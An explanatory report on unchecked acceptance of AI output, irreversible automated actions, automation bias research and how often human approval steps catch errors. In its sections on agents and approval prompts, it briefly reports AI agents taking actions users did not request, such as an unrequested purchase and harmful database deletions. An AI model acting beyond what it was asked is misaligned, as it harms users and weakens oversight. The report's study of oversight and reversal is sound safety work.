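# Unchecked AI output and irreversible automation as causes of failure in deployed AI systems

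## What are unchecked acceptance and missing reversal?

Unchecked acceptance and missing reversal are two conditions that let an automated system's mistake become lasting harm. Unchecked acceptance means using a machine's output, or letting its action go ahead, without testing it against independent evidence. Missing reversal means having no working way to undo an automated action or correct its effects in time. Neither is unique to artificial intelligence (AI), and either can occur without the other, but many failures of deployed AI systems involve both.

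A hypothetical case shows how unchecked acceptance and missing reversal can combine. A dental practice uses an AI system to turn voicemail messages into changes to its appointment book. A patient calls to say she may be a few minutes late on the 14th, and the system records a cancellation. The receptionist confirms it in a list of forty proposed changes without playing any of the recordings. The system deletes the appointment and texts the patient, who does not read the message. A separate booking program offers the slot to someone on the waiting list, who takes it. The practice learns of the mistake only when the first patient arrives on the 14th. The receptionist can restore her entry within seconds but cannot give her back the slot, because the other patient is already in the chair.

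### From error to reversal

The case has five steps: error, acceptance, action, detection and reversal. Harm can be prevented at several of them. If the receptionist had played the recording, the error would not have gone beyond the list. If someone had phoned the patient the next morning, the practice would have found the mistake while the slot was still free.

The receptionist's click was an approval step, a point where a person must say yes before an automated action proceeds. It did not work as a check because a check needs evidence from outside the output, such as the recording, and rereading the list would have provided none. Psychologists have two terms for what may go wrong here. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other available evidence contradicts it, and automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system because it has usually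 worked.

Programs also accept outputs. The booking program was a downstream system, which is a program or organisation that takes another system's output as its input. It treated the gap in the diary as a fact. The diary had no provenance for that gap, meaning no record of where the entry came from and whether anyone had checked it.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 documented incidents and distinguished four ways the late steps can fail after an error. People may not notice the error before it affects others. They may notice it but have no time to stop the action, or try to stop the action and fail. Or they may find afterwards that nothing can repair the damage.

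### What counts as reversal

Rollback, the most complete form of reversal, returns a system to a saved copy of its state before the action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for exact restoration. A full record of the prior state must exist, the party undoing the action must be able to write that state back without anyone else's intervention, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The dental practice may well keep old versions of its diary, and it has authority over them, but the third requirement is not met because the patient from the waiting list has already acted on the change.

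That patient's arrival is an external effect, a consequence outside the system that acted, like a message read or a payment sent. Rollback cannot undo it. The practice can only offer compensation, a new action that offsets the earlier one. For example, it might give the first patient an early appointment the next day and waive the fee. Waghmare and Sufi point out that an action that allows compensation can still do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

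Whether an error can be reversed depends as much on timing as on the mechanism for reversing it. The same correction to the diary would have worked an hour after the cancellation, before anyone accepted the slot. A staged release reduces how much there is to undo by applying a change to a small part of a system first, so that a fault shows before it spreads. The practice could have tried the software on one dentist's diary for a month.

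The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight of high-risk systems, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, mentions both sides of the problem. It lists awareness of automation bias alongside the ability to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. But reversing an output is easier than undoing its effects. An official can overturn a recommendation and still have no way to undo what followed from it.

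### AI that advises and AI that acts

An advisory AI system produces a recommendation, summary or draft, which has no effect until somebody uses it. An AI agent takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, towards a goal set by a user. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this ability to act directly on the surroundings as the one important difference between agents and earlier generative AI.

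In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a journalist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. He could have ignored a bad list of prices, but to undo the purchase he would have to cancel, return or dispute it.

The dental software sits in between, since it acts only after somebody approves. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives separate levels to systems that can only analyse and recommend, systems that need human approval for each consequential action, and systems that act alone within set limits. These levels describe permissions, but if a receptionist confirms every list without reading it, the software in effect acts alone.

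A user who hands a task to an agent that acts alone in effect accepts its outputs before they exist. The risk then grows with each step the agent takes before anyone checks its work. In the preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve staff members writing in their own names, put the chance of at least one harmful action at 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance at each step and T is the number of steps. If h is 1%, the chance over twelve unreviewed steps is about 11%.

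However, keeping AI in an advisory role does not remove the problem. Wang and colleagues found all twelve of their failure types at both low and high autonomy. At high autonomy, the failures were wrong actions that had already happened rather than wrong answers that somebody might use.

### A formula for expected loss

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, express the passage from error to harm as a product of three factors:

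**Expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]**

P(F) is the probability that the system fails on a given decision. Better models and better testing lower it.

P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, which runs from 0 to 1. Srivastava and Sah show that if harm occurs whenever a wrong output takes effect, and never otherwise, this equals the probability that a wrong output takes effect. Under those conditions, P(H | F, A) is close to a measure of unchecked acceptance.

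E[S | H] is the expected severity, the average size of the loss when harm occurs.

Their worked example is a lender that handles 1,000 credit applications a month. 3% of decisions are failures, and each failure that causes harm loses $50,000 on average. If 85% of failures cause harm in a nearly automatic process, the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers let only 15% through, it is $225,000. The inputs, including the reviewers' success rate, are invented, so the example explains the arithmetic but isn't evidence of how well review works. It shows that an organisation can greatly reduce its losses without improving the model.

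One of the formula's two main assumptions is that harm requires a failure. This is often false. If the dental practice tells its software to cancel the appointments of anyone who owes money, the software may follow the rule perfectly and leave a patient in pain. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether a system is fit to deploy, therefore accounts separately for harm from intended behaviour and harm from misuse.

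The other assumption is that the probability of failure does not depend on the level of automation, though Srivastava and Sah concede that it may. An organisation might test a highly automated system more thoroughly, which would lower the failure rate, or use it for so many decisions that more unusual cases arise, which would raise it. If the assumption is false, changing the level of automation changes two factors at once, and the whole effect cannot be attributed to better oversight. Srivastava drops the assumption in *R-BED* and makes every factor specific to the system as configured, including its tools, permissions and controls.

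A variant in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies the probability of failure by the value at risk, the scope of the system's authority and the number of downstream steps before anyone catches the failure. This usefully accounts for how far a failure spreads. But scope has no obvious unit, and damage may not grow in proportion to the number of steps, so the formula is better for comparing systems than for predicting financial losses.

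### Why one loss cannot give a probability

Srivastava and Sah also apply their formula to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost money in 2012 because of a fault in its non-AI trading software. They put the loss at $440 million, set it equal to P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million, and solve for P(F). They get about 0.98, which they read as near-certain failure each time the firm deployed software.

That inference fails because an expected loss is an average over every occasion when something could have gone wrong, including the uneventful ones, whereas $440 million is the loss from a single occasion. Suppose that one release in a hundred failed. The expected loss would then be 0.01 × 0.9 × $500 million, or $4.5 million a release, and the firm could still have lost $440 million when a release did fail. It could have lost the same amount if one release in two failed, so a single loss is compatible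 with any failure probability above zero. To estimate the probability, one would need to know how many comparable releases Knight made (the denominator) and how many of them failed. Srivastava and Sah ask for such denominators when they set out how to test their formula.

The other inputs are also unreliable. They use 0.9, their rating of how automated Knight's trading was, as if it were the probability of harm given failure, and they use an estimated maximum exposure of $500 million in place of average severity. The SEC (2013), the US securities regulator, put the loss at more than $460 million. Using that figure in the same calculation gives a "probability" of 1.02, which is impossible. Their estimate that closer oversight would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million depends on the 0.98, so it is unsupported too. The formula itself isn't affected, because the mistake is in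 the inputs.

### Adding reversal to the sum

The formula has no separate term for undoing an action. The example below adds one by splitting severity into immediate harm and harm that reversal can still prevent. This extension is original to this report, and its numbers are invented.

An organisation makes 10,000 automated decisions, of which 2%, or 200, are wrong. It acts on 90% of the wrong ones, which makes 180. Each of these does $50 of harm immediately, whatever happens next, and another $500 later unless somebody reverses it in time. In symbols:

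**Loss = N × p × a × (I + (1 − r) × L)**

Here N is the number of decisions, p the share that are wrong, a the share of wrong decisions that the organisation acts on, and r the share of those that it reverses. I and L are the immediate and later harm per error.

| Situation | Errors acted on | Errors reversed | Immediate harm | Later harm | Total loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No reversal | 180 | 0 | $9,000 | $90,000 | $99,000 |
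| Half reversed | 180 | 90 | $9,000 | $45,000 | $54,000 |
| Half reversed, half as many acted on | 90 | 45 | $4,500 | $22,500 | $27,000 |
| 90% reversed | 180 | 162 | $9,000 | $9,000 | $18,000 |

In the $54,000 case, raising the reversal rate to 90% saves more than halving the number of errors acted on. That result depends on most of the harm coming late, because reversal prevents only later harm. If the immediate harm were $150 per error instead of $50, either improvement would reduce the loss to $36,000. If the immediate harm were $500 and the later harm only $50, better reversal would cut the loss from $94,500 to $90,900, while halving the errors acted on would cut it to $47,250. These figures leave out the costs of checking and reversal, which in practice could change which improvement is better.

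### Why checking and reversal are not independent

Acceptance and reversal both depend on somebody noticing errors, although the table treats them as independent. Nagaraj and Lee define recoverability as the probability of detecting a harmful action in time, multiplied by the probability of remedying it once detected. An organisation that notices half of its errors in time can reverse at most half, however good its backups are, so it cannot achieve the $18,000 result. Detecting an error also achieves nothing unless somebody can remedy it. Srivastava makes the same point in *R-BED* about stopping failures before they do harm, where a monitor that catches a great deal avoids no loss if nobody can respond in time.

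A less obvious connection is that checks before an action often catch the same errors that people would have noticed afterwards. Suppose that 90 of the 180 errors are glaring and 90 look plausible, and that the organisation eventually notices and reverses all the glaring ones and none of the others. Its loss is the $54,000 in the table. If it adds a check that stops the 90 glaring errors before they take effect, it acts on half as many errors, but its loss falls only to $49,500, because nobody reverses the 90 plausible errors and each costs the full $550. A check that caught the plausible errors instead would cut the loss to $4,500, because the organisation would reverse all the errors that remained. Judging a check therefore requires knowing which errors it catches as well as how many.

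The factors can also worsen together. Nagaraj and Lee simulated a customer-service agent that came under attack in 3% of sessions. An attack simultaneously made harmful actions more likely, widened their reach and cut recoverability from 85% to 25%. Multiplying the separate averages gave an expected financial loss of $838 a session, while the simulation's actual average was $1,775. The settings are illustrative, so the size of the gap means little outside the simulation, but multiplying averages will underestimate the loss whenever the conditions that produce errors also hide them. This can happen without an attacker. For example, a dental practice with half its staff off sick listens to fewer recordings and also misses more of the calls that would have revealed a mistake.

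## Why do people accept AI output without checking it?

People often accept AI output because it has usually been right and because checking takes time. Confident wording, deadlines and the belief that someone else has already checked can also make them more willing to accept it. Psychologists studied several of these influences in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed. They also studied the opposite mistake of ignoring a machine that is right.

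### Errors of omission and commission

A person makes an error of commission by following a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The receptionist at the dental practice made an error of commission when she confirmed the false cancellation. She would have made an error of omission if the software had left an urgent call off its list and she had relied on the list to learn who had rung. An approval step can't prevent errors of omission, because the missing item never reaches the person approving.

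The concern dates from industrial automation. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than remove them. Designers give the routine work to the machine and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. Her first irony, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates it, is that the operator's contribution becomes more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

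In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it when it would help. False alarms often cause disuse, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias in the same decade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises cockpit studies of non-AI automation in which users overlooked problems that the system had failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice.

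Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). On that account, someone monitoring several things looks least often at the one that never seems to go wrong.

### Trust learned from a reliable record

Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system himself shortly before the first fatal US crash involving it, in 2016. Although he knew the product better than almost any customer, he wrote in an email that he had grown so comfortable with it that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, uses the episode to show how quickly a system's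 good performance can reduce a driver's attention.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment shows strong deference to the suggestions, but it cannot show how much of that deference the first ten caused, because every radiologist saw them.

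In a 2016 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

A more reliable system can cause less total harm even if its users catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system's error rate falls from 10% to 2% while the share of errors that users miss rises from 50% to 90%. The share of outputs that are wrong and uncaught still falls, from 5% to 1.8%.

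### Confident wording

Human advisers usually give some sign of uncertainty, which prompts the listener to think again. AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt", as the psychologist Steven Shaw puts it in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). This plausibly makes people check less, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the clinical studies it identified tested the idea directly. A direct test would give people the same wrong answer in confident and hesitant versions. The experiments below instead compare people with and without access to a confident answer, so they measure the combined effect of having the answer and of its tone.

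Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They contrast it with using a calculator, where the person still directs the reasoning. In three experiments, they gave 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

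In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others. People with access opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
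|---|---:|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot set to be right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot set to be wrong | 31.5% |

The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because most people working alone also got these puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the damage. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and confidence did not fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers. Shaw and Nave interpret this pattern as a sign that people stopped deliberating. But the experiment recorded people's answers, and someone who thought hard and was convinced by the chatbot's explanation would have given the same answer as someone who did not think at all.

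Access to AI also makes people less likely to admit that they do not know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people across five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while those who could ask it declined 6% of the time. In a later experiment, where the AI's advice appeared automatically, the figures were 35% and 1%.

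In the experiment that measured confidence, access to AI raised it from 29.6 to 75.9 when no money was at stake, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. A person who can't remember a film has little to check the advice against, so the experiments are a better test of how readily people answer than of whether they neglect evidence. That readiness is still relevant to unchecked acceptance, because people who feel unsure have a reason to look for evidence, and the advice largely removed that feeling.

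### The cost of checking compared with accepting

People can usually accept a suggestion with one click, but to reject it they may have to find the right answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this extra work with 2,784 people, who reviewed supposedly AI-generated readings of carbon dioxide emissions from tables in company reports. Some participants had to correct every error they flagged, which made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions, even though the right figure was in the table in front of them.

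The researchers also varied whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong, but they singled out the effort of making corrections and people's attitude to AI as influences. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured it. Three suggestions may be too few to build or destroy trust.

People also defer more to AI when its answers are harder to confirm independently, according to the medical-education review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This may explain the mixed results for AI explanations. They can increase over-reliance, but *Trusting the Tool* reports that they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A persuasive paragraph may only make checking feel unnecessary, whereas a reference to the exact line of a table makes it easier.

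Paying people for accuracy has had inconsistent results, although it should help if they skip checks because of the effort. Bonuses had no consistent effect in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. Marcoccia and colleagues paid ten cents for each right answer and deducted ten for each wrong one. In one of their experiments, this raised correct answers among people with AI from 11% to 16% and "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8%. People who faced the same stakes without AI said "I don't know" 41% of the time.

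Shaw and Nave found a larger effect when they combined payment with immediate feedback on every answer. People rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% without payment or feedback. The feedback may have mattered more than the money, because it showed people that they had just trusted a wrong answer, but the experiment didn't test them separately. Wrong advice still hurt participants who received both. They solved 64.2% of puzzles correctly without a chatbot and 45.5% when the chatbot was set to be wrong, a gap of about 19 points, compared with about 12 for participants who received neither. Payment and feedback improved people's own reasoning at least as much as their resistance to the chatbot.

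### Time pressure

Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people check AI output less. Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle and others unlimited time. When a chatbot was available, the limit reduced accuracy from 51.9% to 38.9%. Yet people who consulted the chatbot followed wrong advice about equally often, 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. On these puzzles, most people did not use the extra time to check. Earlier findings also conflict, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, suggests that the effect of time pressure depends on the task and its context.

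Deadlines may affect checking differently over weeks than over seconds. Software engineering students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) described losing their judgement over what AI was doing in their projects. Some said that relaxed deadlines, together with a lecture and a lab on working with AI, helped them recover it. They began to test the AI's work in small steps, edit its plans before it wrote any code and ask it to explain the result. A student with a deadline the next morning may not have time for this. The evidence comes from students' own accounts, without a comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of extra time from that of the teaching.

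### The belief that someone else has checked

The dental receptionist may assume that the supplier tested the software thoroughly, while the supplier may assume that receptionists will listen to the recordings. Each then has a reason to check less, and nobody may notice that the check is missing.

Few experiments test this belief directly, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) examined how people respond when told that others have tested a system. It compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as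 still being tested.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested, and in 4.6% when it was not. The description made almost no difference among the public (11.7% and 11.4%). The researchers regard the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, and it would be sensible if the description were true. But the researchers randomised whether the advice was correct, so the description was no guide to its accuracy. Cadets could not have known this, just as a receptionist cannot see how a supplier tested its product.

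### Users, design and organisations

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita trace automation bias to three sources: the user, the technical design and the organisation. Users may misunderstand what a system can do, as some Tesla drivers have. A design may obscure important information. In 2009, a flurry of alerts made it hard for the crew of Air France Flight 447 to recognise that their aircraft had stalled. An organisation's training, rules and default settings also affect how much people rely on a system. The paper's main example of this is the US Army's Patriot missile system, which is ordinary automation.

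During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic engagement the default because operators have very little time to decide about an incoming ballistic missile. Critics said training emphasised rote drills over judgement. The system's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it.

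In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved engaging a misidentified target. The crew's training and doctrine had prepared them to approve quickly. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is in effect fully automatic.

We cannot determine from a case study how much each cause contributed, and the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, found a chain of human and machine failures in its 2005 review. But the case shows why "automation bias" can be a misleading diagnosis. If senior officers write procedures that require operators to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the mistake is the officers', as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out, and telling operators to be more sceptical would not change those procedures.

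### Two trials with AI-trained physicians

Training people in the limits of AI is a natural remedy. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested how well AI-trained physicians resist bad advice from AI. The randomised trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that covered what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

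Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, short written descriptions of fictitious patients. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources, or ignore them. The 22 physicians in the control group received unmodified recommendations. For the other 22, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

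| Measure | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, which is why they are larger than the differences between the groups' raw scores. They also average over all six cases, three of which had sound advice in both groups. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the main score would differ by about 28 points in those cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger than the group average.

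Physicians in the trial were still swayed by flawed AI advice after 20 hours of training. They all had the training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. Both groups also had AI advice, so the trial cannot show that doctors do worse with flawed AI than without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another simulated study, with 223 health professionals, in which wrong advice pushed accuracy below the unaided level.

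The same team, Qazi, Ali and colleagues, then tested a way to warn physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, both groups received advice with errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green signal with a numerical accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

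That is a useful gain, but its size is uncertain because the interval runs from a barely noticeable improvement to a large one. The overall score also doesn't show whether the cues made physicians reject more bad advice or accept more good advice, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the case ratings. The ratings depend on other models disagreeing with a wrong recommendation. Other models may readily disagree with an error that a researcher has planted, but several models can share a mistake that arises naturally, and a green light would then give the physician another reason not to check.

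Small trials like these can establish that an effect exists, because random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was simply better at diagnosis. They are much less reliable for estimating the size of the effect among doctors in general. Invented patients have an agreed diagnosis, so researchers can plant an error and measure its influence exactly, but doctors cannot ask them follow-up questions, and nobody is harmed if the diagnosis is wrong. The error rate is also artificial, and doctors might become suspicious if they see bad advice in half of their cases but stop checking if they see it in only one case in a hundred.

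*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides more reassuring evidence from a real clinic. Researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments into their clinical notes. A classifier could hardly distinguish notes from consultations with and without the chatbot, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is good evidence that physicians weren't copying wholesale, but weaker evidence that they checked the chatbot's assessments. If the chatbot was mostly right, physicians would have written similar notes whether or not they checked it.

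### When people reject good advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when the advice is more reliable. Beck and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that people are especially prone to it after seeing an algorithm fail.

In the West Point experiment, rejecting correct advice was far more common than automation bias. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer by eye, the public followed wrong algorithmic advice in 9.0% of trials and cadets did so in 3.9%. The public rejected correct advice in 45.1% of trials and cadets in 44.4%. These percentages understate both tendencies because they are shares of all the trials compared, including those with right advice and those with wrong advice. Looking only at trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated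 that 18.2% of the public and 8.3% of cadets would follow it.

Even 18.2% is far below the 79.8% in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. One likely reason is that participants in the aircraft task had to give their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas people with the chatbot could consult it whenever they chose, including immediately. *Trusting the Tool* describes asking people to decide first as a known way to reduce over-reliance. It may also make them cling to a wrong first answer. Refusing to switch therefore does not clearly show distrust in algorithms, and it did participants little harm overall because the researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

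Disuse of automation can be as deadly as misuse. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the ship's AEGIS combat system, also ordinary automation, had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military aircraft. The Navy's AEGIS crews were trained to rely on human judgement more than the Army's Patriot crews were, but that did not prevent the disaster.

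Doctors may also gain less from AI than they could. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly alone. Later trials were more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but physicians with AI still did not reliably outperform AI alone. This may be because some physicians rejected correct advice, though asking the AI poor questions could produce the same result.

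### When accepting is reasonable

Relying on a machine is reasonable if it is usually better than the person at the task and the effort of checking outweighs the benefit. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their data support this. If the chatbot had been right on half of the puzzles, people with access to it would have averaged about 51%, compared with 45.8% for those working alone. Access improves average accuracy as long as the chatbot is right more than about 36% of the time. This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way however reliable the chatbot was, and the threshold is low partly because the puzzles are so hard for people working alone.

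Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so that deferring to it could not be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants did not know that. Someone who has found chatbots right most of the time has good reason to expect another right answer, and under the ten-cent scheme, answering earns money on average whenever the chance of being right is above one half. A person can therefore follow a reasonable policy and still accept a wrong answer that a quick check would have caught.

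How much checking makes sense depends on how often errors occur and how much each one costs. Suppose that playing a voicemail costs the dental practice 50 cents in staff time, that a false cancellation costs $100, and that the recording always reveals the mistake. Checking every cancellation is then worthwhile if more than one in 200 is false. The receptionist may decide differently, because she has to listen to every recording, while the patient bears most of the loss from a false cancellation.

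## How often does a human approval step catch a mistake?

People approving an AI coding agent's commands caught about one dangerous command in seven in a study by Anthropic, which makes the agent. The agent, Claude Code, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

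The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. If testers who clicked through prompts quickly were the most likely to reach 50, part of the drop comes from that habit rather than fatigue. The overall catch rate also depends on how long the sessions were. For a developer who approves hundreds of commands a day, 5% may be the better estimate.

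The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and some may have thought that a destructive command could do no harm in a study environment. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and real dangers are often less obvious than the planted ones. The sample was large enough that chance would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way, so the main doubt is whether the result applies to people working on their own projects.

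Anthropic published the study while announcing that an automated check would replace most approval prompts by default. The check had stopped 89% of the same commands and missed only six that a tester caught. The company therefore had an interest in showing that manual review works badly, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, which matters because someone who refused one prompt in seven at random would have caught just as many dangerous ones. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's prompts. If the testers refused safe commands at a similar rate, they were over four times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a safe one, which shows they paid some attention to the content. After 50 prompts, however, they refused only 5% of dangerous commands, hardly more than the ordinary refusal rate.

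Harmful commands also get past reviewers outside experiments. Anthropic used an AI model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested. Flagged sessions are not typical, so this figure is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

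### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they meet four conditions. They must be able to change what the system does or the consequences, know enough to see when to step in, be in control of their own attention and actions, and want to reduce the risk.

A permission prompt, like the dental receptionist's list, may leave out the decisive fact. It shows the command but may not show whether the folder being deleted has a backup. A reviewer needs that information and enough time to use it. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University describes a hypothetical agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who needs 11 hours to verify them. A bank that bought the agent to save time will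 be tempted to shorten the review.

A competent reviewer knows the subject as well as the software. Physicians with general training in AI were still swayed by flawed diagnoses. Sterz and colleagues point to more specific training, in which people practise on a system's actual errors and so learn to recognise them.

Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. They lack it if the stop button isn't connected to anything or if a system can bypass the approval step, as happened with a sign-off at Amazon. An organisation can also grant this authority but discourage its use. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let through outputs they would otherwise have rejected. A manager who must both hire the best candidates and correct unfair rankings may also face a conflict between these duties if the only correction available is to interview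 people whom the system ranked lower.

### Why people miss rare errors

Even a well-informed reviewer with plenty of authority may start to miss errors when errors are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that people reading mammograms missed cancers when 1% of cases had cancer, but found the same cancers when 50% did. Lack of motivation probably doesn't explain the difference, because readers in the 1% condition thought they were assessing real patients, while those in the 50% condition knew they were in an experiment.

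Untrained people searching for targets that appear in at most 10% of images can miss 40% or more of them, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The paper describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets. The researchers inserted short bursts in which targets were common and told people after each answer whether they were right, but this also produced more false alarms.

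An organisation could similarly plant harmless fakes among the outputs its staff review. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker, recommends planting errors periodically and sharing the results with the team. Anthropic's study shows that this is feasible for commands, since the researchers changed only the text on the screen and approving it ran nothing dangerous. The evidence from visual search suggests that reviewers would need to hear about their misses promptly, and that they would then also refuse safe commands more often.

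Adding reviewers can help or hurt, depending on how they combine their decisions. In experiments described in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), pooling several people's judgements usually reduced misses, but it increased them when targets were rare and individuals missed more than half of them.

Suppose three reviewers each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, independently of one another. If two of them must object to block a command, they catch only about 5%. If any one of them can block it, they catch about 35%, but they also block nearly three times as many safe commands as one reviewer would. Real reviewers would probably catch less than 35%, because people pay less attention when errors are rare and the same disguised danger may fool all three.

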